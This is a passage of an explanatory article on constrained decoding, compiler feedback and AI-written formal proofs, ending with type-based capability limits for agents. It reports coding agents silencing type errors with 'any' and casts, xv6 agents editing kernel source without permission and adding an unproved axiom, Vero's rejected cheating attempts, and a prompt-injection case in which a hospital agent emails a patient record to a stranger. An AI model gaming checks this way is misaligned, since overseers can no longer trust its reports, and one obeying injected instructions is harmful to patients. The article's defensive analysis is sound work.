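Some routes never end, because a method can return a function that has the same method. The search therefore ignores most types that are more complicated than the ones it started with. It never approves code that has no valid route, but it sometimes misses a valid route and blocks a good program. The checker also leaves out some of TypeScript, including user-defined classes, most imports, and calls to functions that the program defines later.

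### More programs compile, and a few more work

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming problems. About 94% of the compilation errors were type errors, and the rest were syntax errors. Type constraints reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by about three quarters on HumanEval and by half on MBPP.

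The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less. The paper's introduction gives a relative increase of 3.5% to 5.5%, and its detailed results give averages of 3.5% for programs written from a description and 5.0% for translations from Python. Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval.

Of the 636 programs Qwen wrote for HumanEval, about 130 failed, but only 17 of those did not compile. The rest were well typed but wrong, so even a perfect type checker would have had no effect on them.

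Constraints helped more with repair, in which a model is given a program that does not compile and the error message. Successful repairs rose by 37% on average. The weakest model gained most, going from 11.6% to 20.9% on HumanEval. Qwen, which could already fix most of these programs without constraints, went from 65.4% to 71.2%.

Some programs still failed to compile, because the guarantee applies only to programs that the model finishes. In one case the decoder stopped CodeLlama from writing invalid code to sort a number and steered it to ".toString" instead. The model then added one string operation after another until it ran out of tokens.

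Because their checker covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first let each model write without constraints and kept every program that compiled. They used constraints only to replace the programs that did not compile. Those programs would have failed their tests anyway, so replacing them could not lower the score.

### A replication with the opposite result

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same checker and six models but constrained every program from the start. They ran each model ten times at three temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely token. The models almost always solved more problems without constraints. At temperature 0.1, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3% with them. The difference was not significant in two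 of the 24 comparisons, and the constrained models did not do better in any.

Constraints reduced the share of Qwen's programs that compiled from 98.1% to 90.9%. Programs from weaker models at high temperature compiled more often with constraints, but these models did not solve more problems.

Biagiola and colleagues blame the checker's rejection of valid programs. One HumanEval problem asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to n. Without constraints, a model called a function named isPalindrome and defined it further down, which is legal in TypeScript. The checker does not support this, so under constraints it blocked the name after the letters "is". The model instead completed the name as isNaN, an existing function that tests whether a value is "not a number", and then wrote a helper called isN that is never called, which left the program well typed but useless.

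Such conflicts were common. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints, the checker rejected 982 (23%). The constrained programs also contained choices to which the models assigned lower probabilities. This difference disappeared when both methods solved a problem, which fits the explanation. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports a large distortion in one context, where constrained decoding raised the probability of the function matrix_power from 0.20% to 57.70% and made it the most likely choice.

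Running out of tokens or time accounts for only about 3.5 of the ten points that Qwen lost, so most of the loss must have come from completed programs that were wrong or did not compile.

If the explanation is right, a checker that accepts every valid program should do no harm. This is hard to test in TypeScript because the language is complicated, so Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and checked only its grammar. They gave three models 100 tasks each, first with a complete checker and then with versions that forbade some legal feature. The table shows the percentage of files that exactly matched the correct answer.

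| Checker | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Forbids comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| Forbids all optional spaces | 33.9 | 29.2 | 15.7 |
| Forbids a space before "=" | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

The complete checker helped the smallest model a lot but didn't help the largest, which made almost no grammatical mistakes. Forbidding a single space nearly ruined the largest model's performance, although the space has no meaning in TOML. Forbidding comments had no effect, presumably because the models would rarely have written them anyway. The effect of forbidding a feature therefore depends on how often a model would otherwise use it, which a designer can't judge from the grammar alone.

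A developer can also finetune the model to write programs that the type checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues did this with two models, rewarding any program that passed the TypeScript checker, whether or not it worked. Qwen's HumanEval score with constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but it scored 82.0% without them after the same training. The smallest model's two scores ended up level at about 32%, mainly because its unconstrained score fell. The training problems came from the benchmarks used for the final test, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.

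The two papers contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. Their results differ because Mündler and colleagues left programs that were already fine alone, while Biagiola and colleagues exposed them to the checker's mistakes. Temperature does not explain the difference, since Qwen also did worse with constraints at a temperature of 1, the setting that Mündler and colleagues used. With a checker this incomplete, constraints make sense as a remedy for programs that have failed to compile, but not as the normal way to write code.

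Neither paper tested frontier models. The largest model tested had 34 billion parameters in one paper and 80 billion in the other. Constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and companies that sell access to their best models generally return only the tokens chosen. A company could build a type checker into its own service, but someone would have to write one for each language. A checker for Rust would have to imitate parts of the compiler that total about 600,000 lines.

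### Sending back the error messages

Error messages work with any model and any existing compiler. Unlike blocked tokens, they also explain the fault and let the model change something it wrote earlier.

Four of the researchers who developed type-constrained decoding have since worked on this approach. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on Rust, whose type system is unusually strict about memory. In one of their examples, a function keeps a reference to the first few characters of a message, deletes those characters from the message, and then tries to read them. The compiler rejects this because the reference would no longer point to the right text. Copying the characters before deleting them fixes the error.

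The models had to translate C libraries into Rust and write small programs using libraries whose interfaces had recently changed. On average, 65.9% of their programs failed to compile on the first attempt. When the models could see the compiler's messages and try again up to 15 or 20 times, the failure rate fell to 20.7%.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues then added feedback while the model was still writing. Their tool closes any open brackets in the unfinished program, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and gives the result to the ordinary compiler. They designed it never to reject a program that could still be completed, and proved in Lean that it meets this requirement for a small language resembling Rust. So when a program calls a function that might be defined further down, the case that caused so much trouble in TypeScript, the tool doesn't report an error yet. This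 also means that it detects some errors late. It detected half of the errors within three lines of their source, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only at the end. The share of programs that failed to compile fell further, to 13.1%.

The results for the two commercial models that did best on the translation task show what this was worth:

| Model and task | Measure | No feedback | Feedback at the end | Feedback during writing too |
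|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | Failed to compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| | Passed the tests | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, translation | Failed to compile | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| | Passed the tests | 35.5% | 61.0% | 61.8% |

Ordinary feedback nearly doubled the share of working programs. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, because the models without feedback had only one. Earlier feedback added about one percentage point. By then nearly every program compiled, but more than a third still failed their tests.

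Feedback can also make up for a model's lack of practice in a language. Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, gave GPT-5 56 exercises in Idris, a language with dependent types that few people use. It solved 22 on the first attempt, 34 with the official manual, and 54 with up to 20 rounds of compiler errors and failed tests. On the hard exercises, it spent most rounds getting the program to compile, and the program then usually needed few changes to pass the tests. The comparison with the manual is uneven, again because the number of attempts differed. Still, five rounds of test results from the exercise website, without the local compiler's messages, raised the total to only 27.

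Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models both compiler errors and test results, and found that the models fixed syntax and run-time errors far more easily than logical errors. A type error identifies which two things do not match, while a failed test shows only that the answer is wrong.

### Do models write better code in typed languages?

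GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code and sells an AI coding assistant, says that AI is moving developers towards typed languages. Its *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* reports that TypeScript became the most used language on the site in August 2025, with 66% more contributors than a year earlier. GitHub attributes part of this growth to web frameworks that now use TypeScript by default, and says its evidence for AI's influence is correlational.

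Its argument about reliability is weaker. It cites the finding that 94% of compilation errors were type errors and asks readers to imagine 94% of their failures disappearing. But most failures are not compilation errors, as Qwen's results on HumanEval showed.

Models given the same problems in several languages do not perform better in typed ones. *Multi-LCB* (2026) found the fewest errors in Python and many more compiler and type errors in compiled languages. Wrong answers were the most common failure in almost every language.

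The amount of code a model was trained on in a language probably matters more than the language's type system. GPT-5 solved 90% of Li and Krishnamachari's exercises in Python, 74% in Erlang and 39% in Idris. Types cannot explain the gap between Python and Erlang, because both are dynamically typed. But GitHub has about 24 million repositories in Python, 33,000 in Erlang and 2,300 in Idris. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that models up to GPT-5 did worse in Haskell and OCaml than in Scala and Java, although all four are statically typed.

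These comparisons also treat a compilation error and a wrong answer as equally bad, although a compilation error is less harmful for a developer. A program that fails to compile never reaches a user, while a type fault in Python may. First-attempt scores measure how fluent a model is in a language and leave out most of the benefit of a type checker.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring that benefit. It follows coding agents at work on one company's software, which mixes Python and TypeScript, and counts how many of the recorded changes were repairs:

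| Model behind the agents | TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 41.7% | 48.4% |
| A weaker GLM model run locally | 63.3% | 86.8% |

The paper's explanation is that TypeScript's checker catches some of the weaker model's errors while the agent is still working, before they need separate repairs. This is plausible, and would mean that types help weaker models most. But the Opus figures come from only 48 changes in TypeScript and 95 in Python, so the seven-point gap could easily be chance. The two languages were probably also used for different jobs in the product. Comparisons of human programmers' repair rates have had the same weaknesses.

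### Silencing the checker

An agent that receives a type error can fix the fault or turn off the check. TypeScript makes it easy to turn off the check. The checker does not check values of type "any", and a type assertion, or cast, makes it treat a value as having another type without testing whether it does. In the earlier example, "parseInt(num as any)" compiles. The constrained decoder of Mündler and colleagues also supports type assertions, so it would not have prevented this one.

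*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents with 269 by people, all involving types in TypeScript. The agents added "any" an average of 2.16 times per pull request, and people 0.24 times. Agents also used more casts and more assertions that a value is not missing. Among the agents, GitHub's Copilot removed "any" more often than it added it, while Cursor added it about two and a half times for each removal.

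The ninefold difference may exaggerate the agents' bad habits, because Lee and colleagues counted per request without adjusting for the size of each request. Agents also used more than twice as many kinds of advanced type feature per request, including harmless ones, which would be expected if their changes were larger. The study did not examine why agents wrote "any", so we can't tell from it how often they did so to silence an error.

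Reviewers had accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and rejected 42.6%. They had accepted 25.3% of the requests by people and rejected 2.6%, so most of those were evidently still undecided. The agents' higher acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers overlooked the problem.

It is also unclear how much harm "any" does. Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type? A Systematic Comparison*, counted its uses in 305 TypeScript projects, before coding agents were common. Projects that used it more had slightly messier code and took slightly longer to fix bugs, but bug fixes did not make up a significantly larger share of their changes. However, people may use "any" where they know it is safe, which is different from an agent using it to suppress an error message. A team can prevent this by running a tool that reports every "any", as Bogner and Merkel did, and rejecting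 code that contains one. Casts to a specific type would need a separate rule.

### Answers that must fit a schema

Constrained decoding is used much more widely for data than for programs. The data must follow a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of each. A hospital program might require an answer in JSON, a common data format, with a drug's name as text and its dose in milligrams as a whole number. A grammar can describe most schemas completely, so the decoder doesn't have to reject valid answers as the TypeScript checker did, and companies can build constrained decoding into their services.

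The schema guarantees that other software can read the answer, but not that the answer is right. If a 20 kg child should get 15 mg per kg, or 300 mg, and the model replies 500, the reply still fits the schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this outcome, a wrong answer in a valid form, as the main concern with small models, and argues that the schema can itself cause the mistake. A model often needs to write out intermediate steps, and it can't write out 15 × 20 if the schema allows only the final dose.

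Experiments support this, but they differ on whether the loss comes mainly from requesting a format or from enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. Most of the open-weight models did worse when they had to produce structured output, whether or not a decoder enforced the format. Recent commercial models did almost no worse. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, enforcement caused most of the loss. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points on three open-weight models, while enforcing the format in the decoder lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

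*Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. If the prompt asks for exactly the format that the grammar allows, the decoder removes only answers that would have been invalid anyway. Under this condition, constrained models did better than unconstrained ones in the paper's tests. Problems arise when the prompt and the grammar disagree, or when the model has to reason inside the JSON. This matches what Biagiola and colleagues found with TOML.

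The simplest remedy is to let the model reason freely first and apply the schema only to the final answer. *The Format Tax* found that this recovered most of the lost accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) had models write an unconstrained draft and then a constrained answer based on it. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.24% to 39.0% for a model with one billion parameters, and from 49.36% to 73.92% for one with 1.5 billion.

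Agents rely on schemas whenever they use a tool, because each tool expects its arguments in a fixed form. A decoder can ensure that a request to delete a file contains a properly written file name. *Inference for Reasoning Models* points out that the decoder does not change which function the model selected, so the agent may still delete a file that it should only have read.

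## Can AI systems write the proofs?

Most of the incorrect programs that the stronger language models wrote were well typed. Trying to prove that these programs met a full specification would have exposed the errors, but developers rarely attempted such proofs because they took so much expert labour (about 20 person-years for seL4). *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) addresses this by giving Claude Code each statement to be proved and letting it write the whole proof by any method it chooses.

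The model submits a proof along with its program and, as with compiler feedback, gets any error messages back and tries again. If the proof checker accepts both, the program meets its specification for every input.

### A prover that nobody has to trust

The dosing program is short enough to prove in Lean. This version uses whole kilograms and milligrams:

```
def dose (w : Nat) : Nat := min (15 * w) 1000

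theorem dose_le_ceiling (w : Nat) : dose w ≤ 1000 := by
  unfold dose
  exact Nat.min_le_right (15 * w) 1000
```

The first line is the program. The line beginning "theorem" is the specification that no weight gives a dose above 1,000 mg. The last two lines are the proof. Its first step replaces "dose w" with its definition, which leaves min(15w, 1000) ≤ 1000 to prove. Its second step cites a fact from Lean's library, that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than the second number.

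Suppose a model cites a similar fact, that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than the first. This gives min(15w, 1000) ≤ 15w, which is true but isn't what the theorem states. Lean rejects the proof and prints both statements, which the model can use to correct the proof.

If the model omits the ceiling and defines the dose as 15w, the theorem is false, because a 67 kg patient gets 1,005 mg. A sound checker will then reject every attempted proof.

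An unreliable prover therefore wastes time but can't get a false theorem accepted. If a model finds a valid proof in only 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and nobody has to read the failures. Tests give much weaker protection, because a program that a model keeps rewriting until it passes ten tests may still fail an eleventh.

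How much of the proof the model has to write depends on the language. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts Lean with Dafny and Verus, a verifier for Rust. In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to the program, such as loop invariants, and an SMT solver searches for the proof. In Lean, the model has to find the proof steps itself, though it can use tools that automate some of them.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

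The most striking results so far are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of proved mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that they are fully confident the proof is correct.

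To reach this verdict, they had to establish that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relied only on accepted axioms, but they did not need to follow the argument. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the theorem matched Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis, and the main results used only Lean's three standard axioms.

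OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September and formulated its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But most programs have no formal specification, so a person or a model has to write one first. In mathematics, by contrast, Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis was available before the proof and independent of it.

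### From single functions to whole repositories

Models do well on small programs when they are given the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. This order is consistent with solvers completing much of the proof, but the problems were not all the same in the three languages. On the easier task of verification alone, in Dafny, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

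Two Lean benchmarks, Verina and CLEVER, also test whether models can write specifications. In CLEVER, the model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to the benchmark's own, then write code and prove it correct. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a failure in such a sequence is hard to diagnose, because the cause may be the specification, the code or the model's skill at proof.

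Scores on such chains can be very low. On 687 problems from another benchmark, VeriContest, GPT-5.5 had the best published end-to-end success rate for a single model, at 5.5%. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report 7.8% for their own system of seven cooperating agents, though it had more attempts and more chances to repair mistakes.

Real software also has many parts that depend on one another. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, translated 43 real code repositories into Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. One specification, for a small bank, reads:

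```
∀ (id : AccountId) (ledger : Ledger),
  impl.accountExists id ledger = false →
  impl.getBalance id (impl.createAccount id ledger) = some 0
```

It requires that creating an account that does not yet exist sets its balance to zero. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, because any left unproved could leave a bug undetected. The agents had 90 minutes for each repository. In one version of the task they wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other they proved properties of code that Ye and colleagues supplied.

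| Model behind the agent | Repositories solved, code and proofs | Repositories solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The leading agent proved 87% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code, but it had more trouble with properties that depended on a long chain of intermediate results. The two Claude models scored low partly because they were still writing proofs when time ran out.

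The proof was sometimes easier when agents could choose the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The new code was correct but slower, which the specifications allowed because they covered only the results.

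### An operating system in 102 days

Benchmarks with a 90-minute limit don't measure what experts can do with agents over several months. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe such a project in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which people wrote without planning to prove them correct.

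Their main theorem describes what may appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. To prove even this, they had to cover the whole path from keyboard to screen, including memory management, interrupts, several processors running at once, and power failures at any moment.

| | xv6 project |
|---|---|
| Time from first idea to finished proof | 102 days |
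| Length of the proof development in Rocq | about 1.6 million lines |
| Instructions typed by the two researchers | 6,058, half of them 13 words or shorter |
| Messages produced by the agents | 489,448 |
| Cost | Under $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented computers |

Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, this would be about seven months of one person's time, a small fraction of what seL4 took. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on a logic and a formal description of the processor that did not exist in 2009. A subscription price also may not reflect what the computing cost Anthropic. Still, these differences can't easily explain such a large saving.

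The human work took few hours but was hard to replace. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents effective at proofs once the specification was clear, but poor at inventing abstractions and at reasoning about concurrency. When verifying the file system, the agents described every function by its effect on individual disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to use. The researchers made them introduce the abstractions of a file, a directory and a tree, and the agents then finished the proofs. Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, so the researchers discarded its work and wrote a more precise instruction.

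Agents also made the proof quick to maintain. The theorem concerns the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so any change to the source code breaks many proofs. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times, and an agent typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes. This weakens the old objection that proofs are too much work to maintain while software is still changing.

The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that came with it. One bug had gone unnoticed because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which starts in a different mode from the one the processor's specification requires. On hardware that followed the specification, the kernel would have failed to handle the resulting interruptions. The researchers found another bug while specifying the system's commands. A request to stop process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an empty slot, so that some later program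 would stop as soon as it started. This bug broke none of the kernel's internal invariants, so proving those invariants alone would not have revealed it.

### The empty list is in order

With proofs this cheap, the weakest point is often the specification. Suppose somebody asks a model for a verified sorting program, and the model writes this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
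  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition, on the line beginning "ensures", requires that no item in the result be greater than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which can't have two items in the wrong order. Dafny therefore correctly accepts the program.

The obvious repairs help less than one might expect. The table shows what a program could still return for the input [3, 1, 3], where the right answer is [1, 3, 3]:

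| Postcondition | A wrong answer it still allows |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | [] |
| … and is as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| … and contains the same values as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| … and contains each value as many times as the input does | None |

In Dafny, the last condition is a short line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. Together with the condition on order, it allows only one result for any list of whole numbers. For a list of patients sorted by age, the two conditions would still allow patients of the same age to appear in any order.

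A specification can also be wrong about the inputs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that looks for a number in a sorted list and returns the first position where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. Their four faulty specifications have different consequences:

| Fault in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It accepts any position where the number occurs | A wrong program can pass |
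| It covers only lists without repeated numbers | The proof doesn't apply to some valid lists |
| It rejects −1 as an answer | A correct program fails |
| It also covers unsorted lists | A correct program fails |

The first two faults are more dangerous than the last two because the verifier still reports success. In the extreme case, if no input satisfies the precondition, every program meets the specification. The last two waste effort, but somebody will notice them because the proof fails.

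Even experts can end up with such a theorem. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all remaining work was complete. The agent replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every power failure, so there was never any damage to recover from. An agent had recorded this assumption in a design document, but the researchers had not read it in full. They later replaced the assumption.

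The researchers knowingly left another gap. The theorem about "hello world" limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze immediately would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfies the condition on order. The researchers ruled this out by running xv6 and watching it respond.

### How often do models write weak specifications?

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another group's method for generating verified Python programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, the set of short problems also used to test type constraints, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had checked that they would finish and would not, for example, read past the end of a list, but not that they gave the right answers.

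The figure is evidence that "verified" can mean very little when a developer reports only how many programs the verifier accepted. It doesn't show that Opus leaves out postconditions when asked for them, since the example in the prompt had none and the model followed it.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 specifications from language models and older tools that a verifier had accepted. About a quarter had no content, either because they lacked a postcondition or because the model had changed the code. Many others allowed both right and wrong answers. Houdini, an older tool, had the highest acceptance rates on the two benchmarks (94% and 67%), but only 2% and 0% of its specifications met the paper's standard for describing what the program did. Weak specifications are easier to prove, so a high acceptance rate may mean that the specifications are weak.

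Models do better when they only have to write the specification. Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models did so for between 51% and 58%, and open models for at most 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems they could solve in ordinary code.

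### Testing a specification

The fastest check is to look for a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues wrote a checker that does this in under a hundredth of a second and also requires the postcondition to mention a definition from a separate specification file. The checker can reject a good postcondition written directly in the code and accept a useless one. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the definition "MaxCorrect" requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore passes both this check and the verifier.

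A better method is to run the specification. Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into an ordinary program and tested it on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers. A test with the input [3, 1, 3] and the wrong answer [] would expose the fault in the first sorting specification. Some of their tests came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs, and these revealed faults that the official tests had missed. When they asked a language model to judge the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

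Researchers can also pair a specification with a program they know to be faulty and see whether the proof fails. This catches conditions that are always true, such as a list's length being at least zero, an example from *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026). But a proof can also fail for other reasons, such as the specification being wrong or too complicated for the verifier. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote the specifications that most often made faulty programs fail, but only about a third of those specifications were correct, and the rest failed for reasons like these.

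A proof can show that no program could meet a given specification. Ye and colleagues let agents submit such a proof, or a proof that two or more specifications contradicted each other. These proofs revealed several errors that people had missed when reviewing the benchmark.

Proof is still useful when its specification has only been tested, because a specification can be much simpler than the program it describes. No set of tests covers every case, but a postcondition for sorting is two lines long and stays the same however complicated the sorting program becomes. Once the postcondition is right, the proof covers every input. The remaining risk is that both the specification and the tests omit a requirement. In the system that Vempaty and colleagues built, every verified program had a postcondition that passed their check, but 11% to 15% still failed hidden tests. Most of these failures probably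 came from specifications that did not match the task, although a fault in the tests or in the translation to Rust could also cause a failure.

### What still has to be trusted

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it, and flaws in that program matter more when an AI system writes the proofs. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 10,000. A person who makes three attempts to prove a false theorem will almost certainly have them all rejected, but a model that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Training that rewards accepted proofs could also teach the model to look for the flaw.

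Lean reduces this risk by having a small program called the kernel do the final check of every step, regardless of how a model found the proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written other versions of the kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Several of these programs accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mint, two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The programs also checked an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

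Users of Dafny and Verus have to trust more, because both tools depend on an SMT solver, a much larger program, and on the translation of each program into the solver's language. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), the solver has to produce a certificate for each answer, and a separate, verified program checks the certificate. AI agents built these checkers, and one is as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. For the Rust packages tested, Verus users no longer had to trust the solver, so an agent could not get a program accepted by exploiting a solver bug.

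Most proofs also assume that the compiler is correct, as the one for seL4 did, but the xv6 proof doesn't need to because it is about the compiled kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to trust a formal description of the processor, which came from the organisation that maintains its design, and their own descriptions of the memory and other devices. They compared these descriptions with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. The proof also exposed an error in the processor description, which allowed one processor to restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. Such checks make a mismatch between the descriptions and the hardware less likely but can't rule one out.

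Readers of the xv6 theorem can ignore most of the proof's 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks them. They still have to trust the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, which take up about 4,600 lines, plus some 21,000 for the processor. Together, these are too long to check at a glance.

Agents have tried to avoid proofs they could not complete. While verifying how xv6 creates files, one agent changed the kernel's source code to make the proof easier. On another attempt, an agent added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The original theorem was unprovable because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel that the agent had not noticed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the source code change because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6, and they caught the axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom that the main theorem used.

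Vero likewise rejected attempts as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the leading agent failed to prove, which is about 2% of all the specifications. It checks for extra axioms and for proofs about one version of a function when the computer runs another. Lean's kernel can't detect the second trick, because the proof is valid for the version it checks. To stop agents from weakening the specifications, the grader starts with a fresh copy of the repository and adds only the parts that the agent was allowed to write before checking anything.

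## Can types and proofs limit what an AI agent does?

Kaashoek and Zeldovich could catch agents cheating on the xv6 proof without understanding the model. The same approach can work for any AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as files, commands and web services. Ordinary software carries out each of the agent's actions, so developers can type-check that software or prove it correct without verifying the model, as with the dosing guard.

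Suppose a hospital's agent can read patient records and send email. It opens an outside message containing instructions written for the agent, follows them, and sends a record to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model receives its instructions and its data as the same stream of text. The harm comes from moving data from one tool to the other, which neither a schema nor a list of permitted tools prevents. The request to send the email is well formed, so it passes the schema, and the agent needs both tools for its job, so both are on the list.

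### Types that list what code can reach

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which the agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling its tools directly. Scala is statically typed, so a compiler can check each program before it runs. The programs can access the outside world only through capabilities. A capability is a value that gives the program holding it the right to use a resource, such as a file or the network.

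An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in a function's type which capabilities the function can reach. If f is a file, a function that takes text and writes it to f has the type

String ->{f} Unit

where Unit means that the function returns nothing of interest. A function of type String -> Int, with no braces after the arrow, reaches no capability at all. Such a function is pure. It can compute a number from a text, but it can't write to a file, contact a website or print.

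TACIT keeps secret data in a wrapper. A secret text has the type Classified[String], and the agent's code has no way to unwrap it. The code can only pass a function to the wrapper's "map" operation, which applies the function to the hidden text and wraps the result. "Map" accepts only pure functions. Suppose "record" is a secret patient record, and the agent writes these two lines, adapted from examples in the paper:

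```
record.map(text => text.length)      // accepted
record.map(text => println(text))    // rejected
```

In the accepted line, the function turns text into a number and uses no capabilities, so its type is `String -> Int`, which `map` allows. The result has the type `Classified[Int]`, so even the length of the record stays secret. In the rejected line, the function needs an output capability to print, so the compiler infers the type `String ->{output} Unit`. `map` accepts only functions whose type has no capabilities, so the compiler reports a mismatch and none of the program runs. The compiler rejects the line whether the agent tried to print the record because of an attack, a mistake or a reasonable request.

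The agent can still do useful work with secrets it never sees. It can send a wrapped record to a second, local language model that the hospital trusts and get back a wrapped summary. If the agent prints the summary, it receives only asterisks, while the user sees the text on a separate channel.

Types also limit how long a permission lasts. For example, a program gets access to a directory only during one block of code. If the block returned a function that reads a file later, that function's type would have to refer to a capability that no longer exists, so the compiler would reject it.

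None of this would work if the agent could bypass the type checker, as coding agents can in TypeScript with "any" and casts. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked casts and other ways to drop a capability from a type. Library authors can exempt a module from these rules but must then establish its safety by other means. The underlying type system has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that a further argument is needed to show that safe mode provides its intended guarantees.

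### Secrets kept, tasks completed

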